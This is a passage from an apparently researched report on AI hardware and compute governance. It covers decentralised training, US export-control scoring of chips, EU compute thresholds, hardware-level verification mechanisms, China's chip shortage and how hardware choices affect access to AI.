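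Decentralised networks may be better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so separate machines can do it with slightly outdated weights and send back only text. Epoch AI describes one such project, INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Its developer, Prime Intellect, nevertheless trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster.

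### Who gains from needing less communication?

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 418*, calls distributed training one of AI's most significant "political technologies". If it keeps improving, Clark argues, federations of organisations with poor network connections might train large models together, and a few owners of huge data centres would no longer define the frontier. Clark still suspects that centralised training will always be better, because it has less communication overhead.

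The evidence so far suggests that small groups lack chips more than they lack bandwidth. Clark cites DiLoCoX, a method that Chinese researchers used to partly train a model with 107 billion weights over links slowed to 1 gigabit per second. DiLoCoX ran 357 times faster than the standard method on those links. But the test used only 160 chips, and faster communication would not give a small group 100,000. The researchers also did not disclose how much text they trained on.

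A small group may get further by finding one data centre owner willing to donate computing time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public research project using computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. The full run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B's.

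Large companies, by contrast, can afford millions of chips but struggle to find enough power for them in one place. Lower communication needs remove that limit by letting them spread training across sites. These companies can also use every technique that the volunteers use, with much better links and machines that rarely drop out of training. Lower communication needs therefore help small groups train models that they could not have trained before, but also let the largest companies extend the frontier.

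Decentralised projects could narrow the gap if a network paid contributors as reliably as Bitcoin does, which might attract far more chips, or if frontier spending slowed, which would give them time to catch up. Either change would also make frontier training harder for regulators to detect. For now, a frontier run without one giant data centre would most likely use several very large ones with the same owner.

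## Could governments still steer AI through computing power if the hardware changed?

Governments can try to influence AI by controlling its data, its algorithms, the people who build it or the computers it runs on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that the computers are the easiest of these to control. Researchers use the term "compute governance" for policies that work through computers, such as export controls on chips, legal duties for developers who train very large models, and identity checks on customers who rent a lot of computing power.

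Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can use computing power to steer AI. AI computing is detectable because it takes large buildings and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Computing is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few companies control the supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre GPUs.

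All this evidence comes from digital chips in data centres. The table shows how well each property would hold up on other hardware.

| | Detectable? | Quantifiable? | Excludable? | Concentrated supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog chips | Yes in large clusters, unless they save far more energy than expected | Yes for chips that multiply matrices, no for oscillators | Partly | Less, because older factories can make many of them |
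| Neuromorphic chips | Same as analog chips | Yes for ordinary digital arithmetic, poorly for spikes | Partly | Depends on the design |
| Personal devices | No | Each chip yes, total use no | Hardly, once sold | Yes |
| Training across one owner's sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training across many owners' machines | Poorly | Only with the organisers' help | Weakly | Yes |

### Would the computers still be easy to find?

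A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 million H100s, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2, would draw 1.9 gigawatts before cooling, though newer chips do the same work with less power. An analog machine that needed a quarter of the energy, as Chen and colleagues' figures suggest for short texts, would still draw nearly 500 megawatts, far too much to hide. But with the thousandfold saving that Unconventional AI hopes for, the same capacity would need only 1.9 megawatts, about as much as 1,600 homes, and the site could pass for an ordinary factory.

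If new hardware needed much less energy, developers would probably use much of the saving to do more computing, so the largest sites might stay just as visible. Smaller groups would be harder to watch, because they could use an ordinary building for computing that now needs a power station.

Even today, finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Regulators therefore also need information from the data centre's owner, and sharing it can conflict with customers' privacy.

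### How the United States scores a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gives each AI chip a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is in entry 3A090 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List*:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The score is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits.

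An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, but the multiplier doubles, so the score stays the same.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 661 | about 5,285 |
| Imaginary analog chip | 500 | 4,000 |
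| Imaginary phone chip | 50 | 400 |

Suppose the analog chip takes 8-bit inputs and its converters produce 10-bit outputs. The entry counts only the longest input to the multiplication, so the chip's score is 4,000. Counting output bits instead would give a score of 5,000, above the threshold.

A chip that scores less than 4,800 may still need a licence because of a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. A data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. The analog chip would be in that category if it had 500 square millimetres of modern circuitry, which would give it a density of 8, but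 800 square millimetres would lower its density to 5 and put it in a less strict category.

Density is harder to check than speed because calculating it requires the chip's area. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, could not find the area of some of the chips it classified.

The density rule also treats older manufacturing processes differently. It counts only the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface instead of lying flat. Most manufacturers adopted these at about the 16- or 14-nanometre generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) confirms that when a package combines several small chips, those with the older planar transistors do not count towards the area. Leaving out their area raises the calculated density, so the rule can be strict with a package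 that combines old and new chips. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no countable area, and the entry gives no instruction for that case.

It is also unclear how far the entry covers analog arithmetic. Its examples include in-memory processors and neural processors, but it applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units", and many in-memory processors are digital. An analog chip might qualify because it usually has some digital circuits, for control or for attention. The entry does not specify whether multiplications done by electric currents count towards the score. The bureau could resolve this by changing a few words.

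Spiking chips fit the formula less well because they can skip inactive neurons. About 69% of the values in SpikingBrain are zeros. A chip that skipped them all would do about a third of the operations, so it could do roughly three times as much useful work as its score would imply. The formula doesn't apply to oscillators, because they do not perform the separate multiplications it counts.

### How Europe counts a training run

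The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for models instead of chips. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations as the threshold.

The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A floating-point number is a digital number that combines a whole number of fixed precision with an exponent that scales it. Electric currents and 8-bit integers are not floating-point numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, also counts integer operations, but its wording doesn't cover currents either.

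For most analog chips, regulators could avoid the problem by counting the arithmetic in the model instead of the physical events in the chip. Under the 6 × N × D rule, a transformer with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on any hardware. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines already allow estimates based on a model's architecture.

An oscillator model has no equivalent count of operations. A regulator could count the operations needed to simulate it digitally, but the result would depend on the length of the simulation's time steps, and halving them would double the count. The Act offers a way around this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, based on criteria that include its number of users, its benchmark results, and the cost or energy of training it.

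### Could older factories supply the chips?

Sastry and colleagues' evidence that supply is concentrated covers chips made with 7-nanometre processes or finer. Analog chips often use older processes. TetraMem's chip is a 12-nanometre design, IBM's 64-array chip used 14 nanometres, and the oscillator chips Wang compared used 65. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Many more, including some in China, can make older kinds.

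US rules also focus on advanced factories. A manufacturer that uses a 16-nanometre or finer process generally has to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category. It can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip's score or the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption does not cover chips from older planar lines, so a country that could not buy from TSMC might more easily make analog chips at home.

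Those chips would be much less useful than the H100s they replaced. Nearly all of them can only run finished models, not train new ones. They also have little capacity, so a model with a trillion weights would need more than 15,000 of TetraMem's chips. And digital chips from newer factories would cancel out part of the analog chips' energy advantage.

Governments can also restrict access to fast memory. Entry 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack. A stack that delivers the 1,638 gigabytes per second Ma and Patterson give would be covered unless it was larger than 819 square millimetres, which is far bigger than any real stack. An analog chip that reloads its weights from memory would still need fast memory to run large models well, but one that stored every weight permanently would not. Permanent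 storage could therefore weaken export controls more than analog arithmetic itself, if anyone managed to build it for large models.

The supply of analog chips could also become concentrated. If one kind of memory cell proved much better than the others, the few companies able to make it in quantity would control the supply. But those companies might not be in the United States or an allied country.

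### Approving a machine that keeps learning

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that neuromorphic systems break three assumptions behind AI regulation. First, regulators set compute thresholds on the assumption that more FLOP means more capability, but a spiking chip may do useful work with very few. Second, they usually audit one version of a model and expect people to use that version, but a neuromorphic chip may change its own weights in use. Third, they write data rules on the assumption that training ends before use begins and that the developer can list the data, but no list is complete for a chip that keeps learning from its surroundings.

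A heart monitor that adapts to its wearer illustrates the last two problems. Suppose a regulator approves the monitor and the manufacturer sells 10,000. A year later there are 10,000 different sets of weights, and the regulator has tested none of them. The monitors have also learned from private medical data, perhaps some of it from people who never agreed to its use.

Kashif and colleagues want auditors to study how such a system behaves over time, including which states it settles into and how stable those states are. They also recommend measures such as energy and delay per task, which NeuroBench, a shared set of tests for neuromorphic systems, already reports.

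Their case is strongest for chips that learn in place. They are less convincing when they cite IBM's NorthPole as evidence that FLOP thresholds fail, because NorthPole's arithmetic is digital and regulators can count its operations as they would a GPU's.

AI systems on conventional chips, like those on neuromorphic chips, can keep learning after approval, and European lawmakers anticipated this. Under the AI Act, if the provider of a high-risk system describes in advance how the system may change as it learns, those changes do not require a new assessment. A regulator could also require the manufacturer to limit how much each weight can change, or to switch off learning in safety-critical uses.

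Spot checks would also help reveal common faults, though they couldn't certify each device. If 1% of the heart monitors had become dangerous, testing 100 at random would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Testing 300 would raise that to 95%. But if only one monitor in 10,000 had become dangerous, testing 300 would have just a 3% chance of finding one.

### Does computation measure risk?

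Even on digital chips, the amount of computation may be a poor guide to danger. Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", wrote in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker called fixed thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which adds no training computation. Ansari describes two more methods: distillation from a larger model, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

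Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in many harmless models from universities and small companies. Leaving it unchanged also brings in more models at the frontier, because training runs keep growing. Few models exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when lawmakers chose it in 2023. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also published in 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. In their view, a threshold should not be the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. Computation works well as a filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and it costs little to measure. Testing a model's abilities reveals more about its risks, but it takes longer and can't begin until the model exists.

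The two sides agree that computation does not measure risk directly, but they disagree about how useful it is as a filter if dangerous models can pass through. The filter probably works best for new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. It works much less well once an ability is known, because open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, and some need much less computation. New hardware would strengthen Hooker's objection if it ran capable models whose training nobody could express in FLOP.

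### Controls built into the chips

Thresholds also depend on developers' own figures. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer used. Several proposals would build such checks into hardware or data centres. Ansari assessed 20 of them, and the table gives some of the ratings. The last column is an assessment of how each would carry over to analog chips.

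| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | On analog chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now | Works |
| Checking cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | Works |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near term | Works if the chip has a secure digital part |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Needs a new unit |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Difficult, because of noise |
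| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research | Works if digital circuits control the chip |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run | Speculative | No easier |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

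Proof of training would be harder to check on analog hardware. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and an inspector later repeats short stretches to check that each copy leads to the next. The results should match closely on a digital chip, but noise in an analog chip would change them every time. The inspector would have to accept a wider range of results, which would make a false record harder to detect. A mortal device, whose knowledge exists only in its own circuits, might have no saved copies to check.

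Methods that need only people and records are the most ready to use and depend least on the type of chip. But inspectors can't watch a site continuously, and a cloud company's records cover only its own customers. Software that recognises AI training from power use and other signals has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

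Ansari worries most about time. A way to count operations on the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case no small group of governments could insist on the feature. A shift to analog hardware would lengthen the delay, since engineers would have to redesign some of these mechanisms.

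The mechanisms don't have to be perfect. Ansari suggests making chips that show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted material. A government with a specialist laboratory might defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands without leaving evidence would be much harder. Off-switches also face a political objection, because few countries would want to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off.

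### Where US rules stood in December 2026

US export rules require a licence for the most powerful AI chips, but the government can still approve sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so its score is also more than three times the threshold.

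The printed entry requires a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world. This requirement comes from a January 2025 rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The bureau has continued to tighten controls on companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It issued enforcement guidance in May 2026, and its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the guidance covers both the most powerful chips and products containing them.

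Congress was considering stronger measures. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A former White House official told them it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted. China had objected to the plan in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

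The remote-access provision would close an important gap in export controls, which traditionally apply to physical shipments and not to chips that a company rents in another country. In 2023, the bureau noted that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad.

The tracking requirement comes from the Chip Security Act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Either a location signal or regular inspections would qualify. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be unannounced, because an owner who knew the date could prepare.

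In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term, which supports Foster's account.

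The act, as first introduced in 2025, defined the chips it covered by their entries on the export control list. Under that definition, an analog chip outside entry 3A090 would not need tracking, so the unclear wording about digital processing units would affect both laws.

### What governments could still control

These rules mostly do not cover phones and home computers. Entry 3A090 exempts chips that score below 4,800 if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. EnCharge's EN100, a card for laptops and workstations, would be exempt. It is advertised at 200 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of about 1,600 if those are 8-bit operations.

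Sastry and colleagues support leaving small-scale computing alone. Monitoring it would invade the privacy of a huge number of people, and a single device can do little. Together, 40 million phones with a score of 400 could do as much arithmetic as about a million H100s, but their connections would be too slow for them to work as one machine.

Governments can still regulate the companies that supply on-device AI. A company such as Apple can update or withdraw the model it puts on its phones, and an app store can remove a dangerous app. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers could still punish harmful uses, such as fraud or hacking, on any device.

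Large-scale use is easier to control than private use. If someone ran 10,000 AI agents, each writing about 100 tokens per second, with one RTX 5090 gaming card per agent, the cards alone would cost $25 million and draw nearly 6 megawatts. Batching would reduce the number of cards, but it works best on data-centre chips, which are easier to track. The operator would have to buy or rent so much computing power that sellers, cloud companies or the electricity supplier could notice.

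Governments can also still control frontier training as long as it needs millions of chips. Spreading the training across multiple sites would not hide it, because each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network would draw hundreds of megawatts. All the sites would have the same owner, whom a regulator could question or fine.

Training across many owners' machines is harder to control. A server with eight B200 chips, the minimum for a Covenant-72B participant, draws about 14 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice in an office building. Participants may live in many countries. Ansari warns that a fully peer-to-peer network would have no single point where a regulator could stop it, and cites a sceptic, Mueller, who considers AI computing "just distributed computing". On this view, controlling AI would mean controlling nearly all networked computers, which is unrealistic.

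Mueller's objection is strong against plans to control all AI training, but much weaker against plans that cover only the largest runs. Covenant-72B's training run reached only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A network as fast as Folding@home was at its peak would cross the threshold in about 50 days. Even so, current projects have organisers, such as Pluralis Research, whom a regulator could identify. Regulators would lose this option if later projects had no organisers.

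A government's last chance to control a model as a whole comes when the developer releases its weights. Under the January 2025 rule that extended chip licensing worldwide, the Bureau of Industry and Security also placed new export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. A government could instead require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and to withhold the weights if it fails.

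Withholding one model would delay the spread of its abilities but probably not prevent it. In 2025, models that fit on a gaming card matched the scores frontier models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier, and they came from developers in several countries. If one country required its developers to withhold a model, defenders would have that long to repair vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. A longer delay would need agreement among all the countries whose developers could train such a model.

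## Which hardware choices widen access to AI?

Computing power is concentrated, which lets governments steer AI but also limits who can build it. Access to AI can mean using a finished model, adapting a model to a new purpose or training a frontier model. The table shows how far each hardware choice would widen access.

| | Using a model | Adapting a model | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
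| Cheap on-device chips | Yes, mainly for short tasks | Yes, for small open-weight models | No |
| Analog chips | Perhaps, in devices that run one small model | Hardly | No |
| Larger data centres | Yes, including the strongest models, on the owners' terms | Yes, for people who can rent chips | Only for the few companies that can afford them |

### The cost of adapting and training

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens of its own notes. By the 6 × N × D rule, this takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A gaming card that sustained 50 trillion operations per second would finish in under three hours. The same card would need more than 300,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

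Memory is a bigger obstacle for the hospital than speed. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chip also stores gradients and other records, so this model would need 128 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32. A method called LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the problem by leaving the original weights, W, unchanged and training only a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

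If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The hospital can store the unchanged weights at 4 bits each, and the whole job then fits on the card.

Analog chips would add little here. Most can only run finished models, so the hospital would still fine-tune on a digital machine. If it then had to retrain the model to tolerate analog noise, as Büchel and colleagues did, it would need billions of tokens instead of 10 million. Analog chips might still widen everyday use if they were cheap, but there is little evidence on price, and EnCharge, for example, has not announced one.

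### Who holds the computing power

Most new AI computing capacity goes to the United States, and five American companies own most of the world's total. But the companies that own the chips are not always the ones that train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more computing than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with Anthropic well behind both. Most of the world's AI computing went to other users, and some of it was available to rent. Their share is shrinking, and Epoch AI expects the top developers may take a much larger part of the total within a few years.

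In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year and about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026).

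Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Few governments, let alone universities, could easily pay that. Even China's leading developers have much less money to work with than OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of them together earn about 10% as much from AI as those two companies do.

### China's different chips

US export controls have pushed China towards its own hardware, especially Huawei's Ascend chips. These are digital chips that multiply matrices, so China's experience mainly shows the effects of having slower and scarcer chips, not of computing in a different way.

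Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

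Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The share is closer to 5% if measured against the nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had by late November. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The gap comes mainly from a shortage of good chips, not of electricity. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100 in a server, but China has enough electricity to cover the difference. One Nvidia B200 does the work of more than three Huawei 910Cs, and Nvidia also makes far more chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about 1/25 of Nvidia's.

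Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to supply much more of it by 2028, but by then the low performance of Huawei's chips will be a growing problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also use Nvidia's chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger uses. Chinese companies also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

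Huawei's chips already work well for inference. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that its V4.1 Flash model was handling substantial user traffic on the Ascend 950, a newer chip than those at Horinger. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, the first output token typically arrived after 0.28 seconds, and each user got about 138 tokens per second. The first token arrived so quickly because the system had already processed and cached most of the input. But 138 tokens per second is also fast, and DeepSeek has published the code for others to use.

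Training is harder to assess. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

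### Did the shortage change Chinese models or slow them down?

Some researchers think that scarce chips changed how Chinese developers design models. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, pointed to designs from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that save computation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes scarcity as a likely cause of such designs.

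DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with less than half the bandwidth between chips. The company's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), explains that its engineers avoided a common way of splitting matrices across chips during training because it needs fast links. They also limited each token to experts (groups of weights) on at most four servers, to reduce traffic on the slower links between servers.

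However, the shortage may mainly have slowed Chinese developers. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

A nine-month delay is shorter than the gap in computation alone would suggest. Frontier training computation grows fivefold a year, so making up a 14-fold disadvantage, like that between Horinger and Colossus 2, would take about 20 months. Efficient designs probably closed part of the gap, as did Nvidia chips and distillation from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted through distillation. It is therefore still unclear how Chinese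 developers would do with only Chinese hardware. The next year may be a better test, because in November the US government and American AI companies moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

On present evidence, the shortage slowed Chinese developers more than it changed their direction. Their designs are still transformers, and the technique of using only a fraction of a model's weights for each token did not originate in China. Google researchers published very large models of this kind in 2021, and the public research project Marin uses the same approach. Scarcity gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to refine it, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their priorities partly to government policy.

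A country with fewer chips could not use AI as widely as its rivals, even if its models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's main advantage is its greater computing power, because ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI workers.

### A local copy still comes from somewhere

Unlike a subscriber to a closed model, someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it even if its developer withdraws it, raises its prices or goes out of business. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that many Chinese companies release their weights, while most top American models remain closed. The House committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

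But owning a copy of a model doesn't give anyone the means to build its successor. If the developers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing for a year, their users would go from about four months behind the frontier to about 16. Fine-tuning could not make up the difference, because it can teach a model a hospital's terminology but adds little to its general ability. Users also have to trust training they did not see, and the committee warns that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

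The committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the companies have begun to profit from this. The committee also argues for building an American alternative, so its account of China's motives deserves some caution. The dependence would exist whatever the motive, because an American company could also stop publishing.

A user may depend on one country for the model and another for the chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. A user who buys a gaming card doesn't need a cloud company, but still gets the model from one of a few developers. Projects such as Marin offer another source of models, though Marin relied on a donor for its computing.

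### Who gains when computing gets cheaper?

Many more people can now afford AI of a given ability because its price has fallen very fast. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold drop.

The largest buyers have spent more even as costs have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than costs are falling, and that the biggest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. If the price of a token halves and people use three times as many, total spending rises by half. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Falling prices probably explain only part of the increase, since AI models also became much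 more useful over the same years.

More efficient chips give more people access to abilities that AI already has, but do little to help smaller developers catch up with the largest ones. Suppose a university has $10 million for training, a large developer has $10 billion, and better chips make training ten times cheaper for both. The university can now train a model that would have cost $100 million, but the developer can train one that would have cost $100 billion, so the university still has a thousandth of the developer's computing power.

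Some improvements, such as quantization, matter most to people with small machines, and others, such as 72-chip racks, help only operators with enough customers to use their full capacity.

Lower costs haven't ended shortages either. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic metered use during busy weekday hours, OpenAI set daily limits for some subscribers, and Google restricted free access to Gemini 3. Larger data centres would ease these limits, but Epoch AI estimates in its finance research that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run only 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or about one for every 50 to 250 people. The same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models.

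### Countries with little computing power

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford found AI data centres in only 32 countries, the *New York Times* reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Africa and South America had almost none. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, had to rent computers abroad. Its staff worked early in the morning, when most American programmers were asleep and connections were faster.

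Chinese chips have not yet given these countries much of an alternative. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad. According to TechNode, Huawei's cloud business began offering computing on the Ascend 950 overseas in December, so customers can rent the chips but remain dependent on Huawei. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, proposes that the United States form its own computing partnerships with other countries, which would leave them with a different supplier.

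On-device AI would help most on devices people already own. A $2,500 gaming card costs more than twice the average annual income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. A small model could instead run on a phone, and would keep working when the network failed. A cheap, low-power analog chip would be most valuable in ordinary phones, if a manufacturer ever built one into them.

Most governments can also adapt a model. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 5 billion tokens of a local language would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One server with eight H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, could do that in about 21 hours. For many languages, the harder part would be finding 5 billion tokens of text.

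## Would AI's long-run trends continue whichever hardware won?

The shortage of good chips seems to have delayed Chinese developers by months without changing their direction. Many forecasters would expect any change in hardware to have a similar effect. In their models, AI improves as developers use more computation and better algorithms, and the kind of chip matters mainly because it affects how much computation a dollar buys.

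### How forecasting models count hardware

Forecasters often combine computation and algorithms into one quantity, called effective compute:

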